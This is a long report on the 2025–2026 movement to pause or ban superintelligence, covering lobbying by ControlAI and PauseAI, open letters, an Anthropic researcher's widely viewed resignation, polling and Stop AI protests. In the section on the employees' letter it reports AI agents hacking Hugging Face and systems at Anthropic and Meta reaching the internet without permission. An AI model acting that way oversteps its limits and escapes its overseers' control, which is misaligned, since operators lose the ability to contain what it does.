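The signatories do not call for a pause, a ban or a treaty, and they do not promise to vote for anything. Someone who wants companies to keep building more powerful AI under stricter rules could sign in good conscience. Labour signatories were asking their own government to keep a promise from the party's 2024 manifesto. Ben and Severin said the early supporters had agreed to "publicly stand against ASI development" (artificial superintelligence), which goes further than the text they signed.

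Lgonza's post treats the statement as a lot to ask of legislators, because they are signing an unfamiliar and somewhat controversial claim. That is fair for the sentence about superintelligence, but the governing party had already adopted the only policy that signatories request.

### How the campaign compares with others

Lgonza's post evaluates the campaign in detail, but it is not independent. Its writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that collaborates with ControlAI and whose founders include ControlAI staff. ControlAI also commented on a draft. The writers disclose all this and invite criticism.

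One evaluation compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, chosen for variety, that had all been fairly successful. It estimated how quickly each campaign had recruited supporters, how many staff it had used and what advantages it had started with, such as famous backers or friends in Parliament. The evaluation concluded that ControlAI was among the fastest and most efficient, although it had started with none of these advantages. It also concluded that giving ControlAI more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence.

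The table shows ControlAI and the four campaigns most useful for comparison. The rates follow from lgonza's figures.

| Campaign | Aim | Supporters | Time | Supporters per year | Per parliamentary staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Regulation of the most powerful AI | 125 legislators | 16 months | 94 | 31 |
| People's Pledge | Referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 | 17–29 |
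| Zero Hour | Climate and Nature Bill | 192 MPs, 54 peers | 5.5 years | 45 | 22–45 |
| The Big Ask | Binding climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | 6–12 |
| Results UK | International development | Over 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | 9 | 1–2 |

ControlAI's lead shrinks if we count only MPs, who matter most for legislation. Of its 125 supporters, 32 sat in the devolved legislatures and about half of the rest were peers. That leaves about 46 MPs, or 35 a year. Zero Hour also recruited about 35 MPs a year, and the People's Pledge recruited 87. Zero Hour and ControlAI also recruited roughly the same number of MPs per member of parliamentary staff, though Zero Hour had 75,000 registered supporters to put pressure on MPs.

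The claim that ControlAI started without public support is also doubtful, since its own 2023 poll had found that a majority supported a global ban. Most of those polled had probably not thought much about the subject, but staff could still tell MPs that the policy was popular.

Still, 46 MPs is about 7% of the House of Commons, which is impressive for three people working on such a strange subject. The conclusion about cost-effectiveness needs much more evidence, because it depends on how much signatures change what governments do. The analysis acknowledges that many campaigns stall between winning support in Parliament and changing the law. It also found at least 530 documented meetings on AI between ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to late 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. ControlAI mostly briefed backbenchers, who can embarrass a government but do not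 set its policy.

### Two debates, an amendment and a bill

The House of Lords debated superintelligence twice in January 2026, and ControlAI counts both debates among its results. It had spent a year briefing peers on the subject, which probably helped. But Lord Fairfax, who opened the first debate, based his question on a warning from the head of MI5 about autonomous AI that might evade human control (Parallel Parliament, 2026), so he might well have asked it anyway. In the second debate, the minister opened her reply by stressing the technology's "transformative potential" (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

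In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a ControlAI supporter, proposed an amendment to the government's cyber security bill. He had drafted the amendment with ControlAI's input, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. It would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* suggests that the amendment could put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time. The power would apply only once something had gone badly wrong, so companies could keep training more powerful systems until then. As of early May, MPs had not considered the amendment.

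Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, which he presented on 8 September, is the clearest example of ControlAI's influence. ControlAI wrote it with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Sobel used a procedure that lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely pass because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support.

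Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back the bill and seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The letter is better evidence of support for the movement's aims than the 125 signatures, because its signatories endorsed a ban.

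The government refused. Its reply to one of the signatories, recorded in *Artificial Intelligence* (Goldsmith and Wood, 2026), restated its policy of leaving existing regulators to deal with most AI at the point of use. The bill's second reading was due on 13 November, but MPs apparently did not debate it then. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described a debate planned for 19 November as the first on that subject in the Commons chamber.

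Others were pressing the government at the same time. The day before Sobel presented his bill, the AI minister told Parliament about several incidents that summer in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended (Narayan, *Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). A week later, Parliament's human rights committee demanded a comprehensive AI law (The News International, *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats*, 2026). In October, the government was still struggling to agree on how far its rules should go, according to Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026).

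Burnham took a firmer line on 30 November, when he told a committee of MPs that humans had to remain in control of AI. He proposed four principles for international talks: human control at every level, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he said the idea had come from the government's AI Security Institute, conversations with leading AI companies, including Anthropic, and other world leaders. The institute had just warned him that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

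He did not list campaign groups, and the institute's warning and the attacks would be enough to explain his change of tone. ControlAI may still have had some effect, since it had briefed the prime minister's office before May 2026 and politicians do not always credit lobbyists.

### PauseAI in London and Brussels

PauseAI UK has also had successes in Parliament, with far fewer paid staff. In August 2025 it published an open letter to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. More than 60 politicians signed it, from more than ten parties by PauseAI's count. The signatories accused DeepMind of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments it made at the 2024 Seoul summit. TIME had established that the company did not let the AI Security Institute test its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release.

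Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, a couple of months after the letter, and PauseAI UK takes some credit for this. A company with its headquarters in London has reason to care when dozens of British politicians accuse it of breaking its word. However, the institute was already testing other companies' models and had its own reasons to press for access, and the article in TIME was itself embarrassing. The letter may have helped, but the order of events is the only evidence that it did. The signatories were also holding Google to a promise it had already made, so their signatures are weak evidence that they support a pause.

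Some of them spoke in a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber, on 10 December 2025. The debate might well not have taken place without PauseAI UK, which proposed it, sent a briefing to every MP and drafted some of the speeches. Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who opened the debate, thanked Joseph Miller and Jonathan Bostock of PauseAI by name, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament (2025).

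It is less clear whether the debate achieved much. Mohamed warned about extinction but asked for an AI bill and perhaps a dedicated select committee, not a pause. Other MPs talked about biased algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots that give dangerous health advice. Ben Spencer, speaking for the Conservatives, called it "naive at best and dangerous at worst" to expect hostile states to obey international protocols on AI. The minister would not commit to a bill, and Westminster Hall rules do not allow a vote on the subject of a debate. Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, who took part, secured the Commons debate of November 2026, so PauseAI UK may have helped to keep him interested.

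PauseAI UK has since taken up smaller measures. It wants companies to be liable for harm that AI causes, and proposes that cyberattacks that use AI in new ways be reported to the AI Security Institute. Its leaders consider a liability law the most useful law Britain could realistically pass soon. Neither measure would stop anyone from training a more powerful system, but both give volunteers something to discuss with MPs who would never support a pause.

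In February 2026, PauseAI held a conference in the European Parliament after two days of training for its organisers. The speakers included Stuart Russell and Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the EU AI Act. Benifei argued that the code of practice under the act could also cover AI that companies use only internally. That would matter to campaigners, who worry about unreleased systems speeding up AI research. Several participants later met their own members of the European Parliament, but the event has not led to any change in EU law so far.

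### Congress and Canada

PauseAI US follows a similar approach in Washington, where it held its own PauseCon in 2026. After a lobbying workshop, volunteers from as far away as Alaska visited congressional offices. PauseAI US had arranged meetings for at least sixty people. The volunteers asked for a treaty to halt frontier AI and for public statements about the risk of extinction. As a more moderate option, they could ask for support for the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal that would set up federal testing of advanced AI. The bill had been stuck in a Senate committee since the previous autumn.

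Most of the volunteers' meetings were with staffers. One participant, who works at MIRI, thought the staffers asked good questions but found it hard to judge the meetings' effect, because being friendly to visitors is part of a staffer's job. Connor Leahy of ControlAI told the volunteers about a ruder staffer, who had asked him if he was one of "the idiots who want China to win". Leahy replied that pausing unilaterally would be foolish and that he wanted a negotiated deal, which seemed to make the staffer reconsider.

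ControlAI has also lobbied Congress, with little more than one full-time employee. In about nine months it briefed 18 members, as well as staff in more than 90 offices. Over 30,000 people in Britain and the United States have used its website to send their legislators more than 160,000 messages.

PauseAI's most impressive American claim is that its volunteers "and others" contacted their senators to get a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation removed from President Trump's budget bill. The Senate struck it out in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. The moratorium's other opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, who carried far more weight than calls from a small campaign group. The margin makes the result look more certain than it was, since a compromise had collapsed only the day before and many senators joined the winning side once the outcome was clear. Calls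 from constituents may have mattered a little before then, but the moratorium would almost certainly have failed without PauseAI's calls.

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the American bill closest to what pause groups want. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). PauseAI's condition for lifting a pause could take much longer to meet.

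The bill has little chance in a Congress that Republicans control. It had backing from well beyond the pause groups, including from employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the heads of several AI companies were asking for some form of regulation. Eight days before the launch, Sanders had spoken at a conference on AI legislation called the Pro-Human Assembly, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). ControlAI works with legislators in several countries on similar bans, but there is no public evidence that it shaped this one.

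ControlAI's influence is easier to see in Canada, where one employee briefed about 100 legislators in nine months. Parliamentary committees then held a series of hearings on superintelligence and other AI risks, with witnesses including ControlAI staff, Max Tegmark and the head of MIRI. The committees might have held hearings on AI anyway, but probably not with so many witnesses who wanted to stop superintelligence.

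### Where governments stood in December 2026

No national government had endorsed a pause by early December 2026, and none of the main British or American parties had adopted one as policy. Support came from individual politicians, most visibly on the left of the Democratic Party and among the British signatories of September. Lake wanted Britain to restrict the development of "runaway machine intelligence", a position close to ControlAI's. He presented the debate as a credit to Plaid Cymru. The Liberal Democrats had called for an international AI safety agency, which could enforce a pause but would not have to.

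| Government | Response to calls for a halt | Weaker measures |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Refused to back Sobel's bill | Four principles for international talks; testing by the AI Security Institute |
| United States | Trump opposes strong regulation; Congress has not passed a ban | Voluntary promises by six companies to form safety teams and hire outside auditors |
| European Union | No halt | The AI Act, with binding duties for developers of the most powerful models |
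| California | No halt | A 2025 law requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents |

Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). His government has therefore postponed the binding regulation that ControlAI's first 125 supporters asked for.

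Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three other bills from American legislators that would let the government block dangerous models. One, the draft SAFE AI Act, would also let officials limit how fast AI capabilities grow. It is the closest proposal to a pause with any Republican support, though only one Republican legislator has backed it so far. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR recently measured, it would grow 32-fold in that time.

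## Open letters, books and warnings from insiders

Most people are more likely to hear the case against superintelligence through a letter signed by someone famous, or from an employee who has quit an AI company, than through a march or a lobbyist. Pause groups control few of these warnings but rely on them heavily, since the public has more reason to believe a Nobel laureate or a current Anthropic researcher than a campaign volunteer. The warning with the largest audience so far came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and his announcement drew over 150 million views within two days.

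### From a priority to a prohibition

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", on a level with dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Critics had disputed details of the pause letter in March, but they had little to dispute in the new statement because it proposed no remedy. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it.

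Signing required no sacrifice from the companies, and all three went on to train more powerful systems. Campaigners still often use the statement to tell sceptics that the people building AI have themselves acknowledged the danger. ControlAI's statement for British legislators starts from this point. In the week of Coxon's resignation, Geudens (2026) cited the sentence in *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’* to show that Coxon was "hardly alone".

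The Future of Life Institute asked for much more in a statement on 22 October 2025. "We call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence," it reads. The prohibition would stay in place until there was both scientific consensus and public support for lifting it.

The signatories came from both ends of American politics and included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed, as did Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. The total later passed 100,000, about three times as many as had signed the pause letter. This range of signatories makes it harder for either party to treat the issue as the other side's cause, though Bannon and Rice would probably disagree about almost any treaty to implement the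 prohibition.

The three company heads who had said in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority did not sign the call for a ban on building superintelligence.

### The book

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods at all like today's, everyone on Earth will die. Their claim is much stronger than that of Hinton and most other prominent signatories, who think catastrophe is possible but not likely.

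The book starts from the worry that training can give a system goals nobody intended. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who use contraception and calorie-free sweeteners. They argue that a superintelligence's goals would likewise match its training only loosely, and that hardly any of the goals it might have would be best served by keeping people alive.

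The step most open to dispute is the claim that an AI whose goals only loosely match what its developers intended would end up killing people. Present models mostly do what users ask, and a critic can argue that developers will keep correcting small mismatches as systems improve. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that good behaviour in a weak system is poor evidence of how a system would behave if it were strong enough to achieve its goals against human opposition.

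The book reached *The New York Times*'s bestseller list soon after publication. MIRI had spent months asking supporters to pre-order copies, which boosts first-week sales, so the ranking partly reflects how well it had organised people who already agreed. MIRI also used the book to recruit. Its website invited readers to pledge to march on Washington if 100,000 people did the same, but only about a thousand committed.

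### The employees' letter

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support a mechanism to "deliberately pace" AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*. They were particularly concerned about the automation of AI research, which could let AI systems improve their successors faster than people could check them. The number of signatories rose to nearly 1,400. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, noted that they included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

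The employees wanted governments and companies to have the means to slow down, but they did not ask for a pause. Their proposal resembles the "Off Switch" that Barnett and Scher recommend building before anyone decides whether to use it. The employees' mechanism would apply to every company at once, like the pause that PauseAI asked company heads to support in February. Pause campaigners can still quote the letter against the claim that only outsiders want to slow AI down.

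The letter followed the news that OpenAI's agents had worked together to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Systems at Anthropic and Meta also got onto the internet without permission. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards. But on 28 August, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model at the time, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

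### Coxon's resignation

Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. On the evening of 8 September, California time, he announced on X that he had resigned. In seven posts he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power, and that people building them "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that executives toned this down for the press but expressed fear in private.

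Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not fully taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had, but believed they must get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He urged researchers at both companies to consider whether to keep working quietly or demand different conditions. Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* reported that he also suggested preventing a race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. PauseAI wants something similar, although Coxon raised it only as a possibility.

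His posts contained no inside information about particular misconduct. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he expected the pressure to lead to corners being cut. He had been there for only four months and worked on making models more capable, not on safety. But he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gained nothing from praising the company. He still held shares in OpenAI.

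Who agreed with Coxon mattered more than what he said. Within 90 minutes of his first post, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance at over 10% within the next decade. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

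The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that Hubinger's number is a personal guess, not a measurement. It also covers a longer period than Coxon's "end of the decade", although many people conflated the two. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists similar estimates that Hinton, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei had already made public. The news was that the person responsible for solving the problem at a leading company had said openly that the company did not know how.

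Others at the companies backed him up. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Anna Wang, who had moved to Anthropic from Google DeepMind, said the fear was common among her peers. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected nine such warnings, including Coxon's. The nine who posted are a poor sample of the industry, because employees who thought Coxon was wrong had less reason to speak up. The July letter is better evidence that concern is widespread, but its signatories endorsed a milder claim.

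Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published a day earlier, accepts that self-improving AI is dangerous, but he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) concludes that Amodei agreed with Coxon about the problem but rejected his solution. According to *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026), Musk and Sam Altman publicly agreed with Amodei's essay within a couple of hours.

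### "Crunch Time is Now"

PauseAI's leaders thought they might never get a better chance. In *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything*, about a week after the resignation, Fournes told people who work on AI safety to abandon whatever they were doing and spend the next few days on politicians, journalists and protests. He described himself as "Hopeful, stressed, terrified, ecstatic." He believed events had opened the Overton window, the range of policies people consider acceptable to discuss, about as wide as it would ever go.

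Fournes asked readers to urge Trump to negotiate a pause treaty with Xi Jinping, which he said might win Trump a Nobel Peace Prize, and to urge Andy Burnham to announce a summit to draft the treaty. He wanted other governments to act within their own borders and put pressure on Washington. He advised volunteers to work through existing organisations, which had more to do than they could manage, and to approach conservatives as readily as anyone else. He said cold calls had a surprisingly good chance of success, because politicians and journalists wanted to talk about the subject and knew they lacked the technical knowledge.

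By early December, neither Trump nor Burnham had done what he asked. Fournes was probably also wrong to measure the opportunity in days. The Sanders bill came two weeks after the resignation, and PauseAI's largest rally more than two months after it. Rushing still made some sense, since nobody could have known in September how long the interest would last. But it also took researchers away from their work, and a campaign can't often ask everyone to drop everything.

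### Why this warning spread

Safety researchers had been publicly resigning from AI companies for years. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026. Unlike Coxon, both had worked directly on safety, but neither reached nearly as many people as he did. Lichtenberg compared the view counts, and Coxon's first post had 169 million views by later counts.

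| Who resigned | When | Main warning | Views of the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | Safety had lost out to "shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | "The world is in peril" from several crises | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | Companies are "gambling with our lives" | Over 150 million in two days; 169 million within a week |

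Coxon's post therefore had about 28 times as many views as Leike's. A view means only that a post appeared on a screen, and one person can account for several. The later post in which Coxon said AI could kill everyone had about 24 million views when the first had over 150 million, so most people probably scrolled on after the opening accusation. Many others would have seen the claim in Hubinger's post, which had 40 million views by then.

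Coxon's clearer message may be part of the explanation. Coxon told readers that they might die soon, and named the companies responsible. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical", but it mainly criticized priorities at one company. Sharma's letter was vaguer still. He attributed the peril to "a whole series of interconnected crises", and Gizmodo made fun of the book he cited to explain them. PC Gamer quoted a joke that the AI safety resignation letter had become "a distinct literary genre". But Hinton had been just as plain when he left Google in 2023, so clarity can't be the whole explanation.

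The summer's hacks may better explain why Coxon's resignation drew more attention than Leike's or Sharma's. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, argues that the attack on Hugging Face gave people a concrete example of AI going out of control. Leike and Sharma had nothing comparable to point to. But the employees who signed the July letter did, and they included far more senior people than Coxon, yet their letter caused much less of a stir. This may be partly because a request for a mechanism to pace development is less exciting than a resignation.

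Lichtenberg's preferred explanation is the backlash against data centres. Opinion in the United States turned against them in February and March 2026, and by September at least 71% of Americans in two polls opposed having one nearby. People who already resented AI companies may have been readier to believe the worst of them. But Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning, and the hostility was well established by July. The backlash may therefore explain why the public was receptive in September, but not why this post in particular took off.

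According to paddo, the decisive difference was that Coxon's colleagues confirmed what he said. The timing fits this explanation, and Hubinger's reply alone had more than six times as many views as Leike's resignation. Altman did reply to Leike's warning, saying that OpenAI had a lot more to do, but he was conceding a point about priorities. Hubinger agreed that the technology might kill everyone and gave a numerical estimate of the risk.

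Coxon also had help. *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. Some critics saw this as a sign of a coordinated campaign. But advance interviews are normal, and Hinton gave one to *The New York Times* when he left Google, so they cannot explain a difference this large.

Luck must have mattered as well. Lichtenberg mentions what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. Small early accidents can decide which of several similar posts starts one. Most likely, the hacks and Hubinger's agreement made Coxon's warning more credible than earlier ones, and luck did much to determine whether it reached ten million people or 150 million. If so,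 campaigners can prepare for another such moment but can't count on producing one. The size of the audience is also not evidence that Coxon was right.

### How much opinion changed

At first sight, the polls suggest that the warning convinced people. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared eight days after the resignation. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

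Earlier polls make this look less dramatic. In a 2023 survey for an advocacy group, 76% of American voters already thought that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. In a YouGov poll that year, 46% were concerned that AI would end the human race, which is a stronger claim. MarketingProfs reported that the YouGov figure was 36% by late 2024. Differences in wording can easily change poll results more than any single news story does.

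Quinnipiac itself makes the best comparison. In September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. People may have become more afraid of extinction without changing their minds about daily life, but there was no general turn against AI. The share who think AI is developing too fast also shows no sign of rising. *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (Tech Newsday, 2026) put it at 71% in May, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported 64% in October. Different pollsters asked the question, so this does not show a fall either.

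| When | Pollster or source | Result among Americans |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | YouGov | 46% concerned that AI will end the human race |
| Late 2024 | YouGov, reported by MarketingProfs | 36% concerned about the same thing |
| May 2026 | YouGov, reported by Tech Newsday | 71% say AI is moving too fast |
| September 2026, after the resignation | Common Dreams | 63% fear AI could end humanity |
| September 2026, after the resignation | Quinnipiac University | 73% concerned that AI could threaten human survival |
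| October 2026 | AP-NORC, reported by Ortutay and Sanders | 64% say AI is developing too fast |

Over the longer run, concern has grown mainly on the left. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows it rising from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, but barely changing among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. This should worry campaigners who hope to keep the issue out of party politics. Republican politicians did respond to Coxon. Senator Ted Cruz called his words "scary as hell", but also said that a pause was impossible because China would not stop, and that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American.

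Fearing extinction is also different from wanting a halt. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, which is roughly PauseAI's position, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans preferred slowing development to stopping it. More than three-quarters of the public in the Quinnipiac poll wanted AI development to at least slow down, but on this evidence most of them are closer to Amodei's position than to PauseAI's.

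Many people who think AI is likely to cause human extinction still give it little thought. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters from a few months before the resignation. In that poll, 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, but only about 2% of all voters both thought so and ranked AI among their two most important issues. Some of the other 25% may have felt that they could do nothing about it, or may have given the pollster an answer that they didn't act on in their lives.

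Action after the resignation was rarer still. "Tens of thousands" of people signed up to PauseAI's campaign, at most one for every 1,700 views of Coxon's first post, and the November rally drew about one person for every 169,000 views. A low rate is unsurprising, since many of the views came from people who live nowhere near a PauseAI group. Even a small fraction of that audience was a large gain for a small movement.

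Coxon was also responsible for less of the political response than it might seem. The Labour MP Alex Sobel presented his bill for a ban in London on 8 September, hours before Coxon posted anything, though Lichtenberg counts it among the reactions. Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on his own bill. The resignation gave both men a far larger audience for bills they would have introduced anyway.

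## Blockades, hunger strikes and violence

A few campaigners who find marches and lobbying too slow have chained the doors of OpenAI's headquarters and gone on hunger strike outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These protests were all nonviolent, and most involved members of Stop AI, a small group whose press conferences in 2026 drew only about 20 people. In November 2025, however, one of Stop AI's founders allegedly threatened to murder OpenAI employees. In April 2026, a man who had posted in the online forums of both PauseAI and Stop AI allegedly tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home.

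### Why some campaigners broke the law

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. Both had been involved in PauseAI, but they wanted to use civil disobedience, which PauseAI rejects. "I kicked them out," Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Fortune. Reichstadter already had a long record of civil disobedience, including climbing a bridge in Washington in 2022 after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion.

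Their main reason was urgency. Wynd Kaufmyn, who taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years, joined their blockades because she saw a "credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years", according to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*. She asked what others would do if they believed that. Someone who believes it has little reason to wait for a treaty that could take a decade.

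Stop AI also wanted attention. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, an October 2024 post, one of the group's organisers hoped that a small blockade would be a nuisance to OpenAI and show worried people that they could act. Stop AI's press release went much further, claiming that a small group could "very easily" stop the development of AGI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. The organiser thought that stopping AGI would take many communities working together.

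The press release also put the probability that AGI would cause human extinction above 99%. The organiser defended this figure by arguing that such a system's failures would build up until one was lethal. Even if that is right, it gives a reason to expect extinction eventually, but not within three years. The organiser also thought AGI within a year made no sense. One reader warned that the figure would make Stop AI look like "an easily dismissible crank". Another replied that the public rarely checks what experts think, and that climate groups had succeeded despite going beyond the science.

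### The blockades

Stop AI blocked the road outside one OpenAI office in San Francisco on 12 September 2024, and the entrance to another on 24 September and 21 October, according to the group's events page. Kirchner and Reichstadter planned to return after each arrest until a court kept them in custody.

The blockade that led to a conviction took place on 22 February 2025, when protesters chained and padlocked the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of them. OpenAI called the police, who told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. The protesters refused, and police cited them and cut the chain, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering With Business After Chaining Doors*. It was a Saturday and the offices were closed, so the blockade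 probably had little effect on OpenAI's work.

Reichstadter went back to OpenAI's headquarters in December 2025, apparently in breach of a court order, and police arrested him again. In August 2026 about 13 students used similar tactics, occupying OpenAI's Washington office for two hours (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*).

### The trial

The defendants admitted blocking the doors and planned to plead necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. In California, defendants must show that they acted in an emergency, had no adequate legal alternative and did not create a greater danger than the one they were trying to prevent. They must also have reasonably believed that the act was necessary.

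An acquittal would not have ensured that Stop AI could keep blocking OpenAI's entrances, although its organiser hoped it would. A jury's acquittal in one case does not bind other courts, and OpenAI could still have asked police to remove protesters or sued them for damages.

The defence also wanted Altman to testify about the danger of AI. In November 2025 a member of the defence team served him with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre, which made national news. A judge quashed the subpoena the next month.

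After several delays, Kaufmyn became the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. The computer scientist Stuart Russell testified as an expert witness. In June 2026 the jury convicted her of interfering with a business, trespassing, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. According to her lawyer, the judge dismissed the business interference charge over free speech concerns.

Neither the district attorney nor Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* mentions whether the judge let the jury consider a necessity defense. The defense would have been hard to prove anyway. Russell could help show that fear of AI was reasonable, but the protesters had a legal alternative a few feet away, and locking an empty office was unlikely to prevent any harm.

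The judge sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she had to serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She also owed fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service. Democracy Now! said she was believed to be the first person jailed for protesting against AI. Reichstadter had been in the same jail the previous December, so Kaufmyn was at most the first to serve a sentence for such a protest.

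Stop AI had presented the trial as the first time ordinary jurors would consider the threat of extinction, but it drew little attention. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that Gazetteer was the only news outlet to respond to the group's emailed press release by attending its press conference before one of Kaufmyn's court appearances. Even before Kaufmyn was sentenced, she and her colleagues had begun to demonstrate outside City Hall instead, because they had decided that it was up to politicians to stop the companies. PauseAI had reached the same conclusion in 2023.

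### The hunger strikes

In September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He demanded that Dario Amodei meet him, acknowledge the existential risk from AI and call for an end to its development. Amodei did not respond. Reichstadter ended the strike after 30 days, when he said his "body was beginning to shut down".

Michaël Trazzi, who later started Stop the AI Race, and Denys Sheremet held a shorter hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London that month. Trazzi stopped after about a week for medical reasons, and Sheremet after 16 days. They wanted Demis Hassabis to say that his company would stop releasing more powerful models if its main competitors did the same. Google DeepMind told journalists that safety was a priority but did not make the promise.

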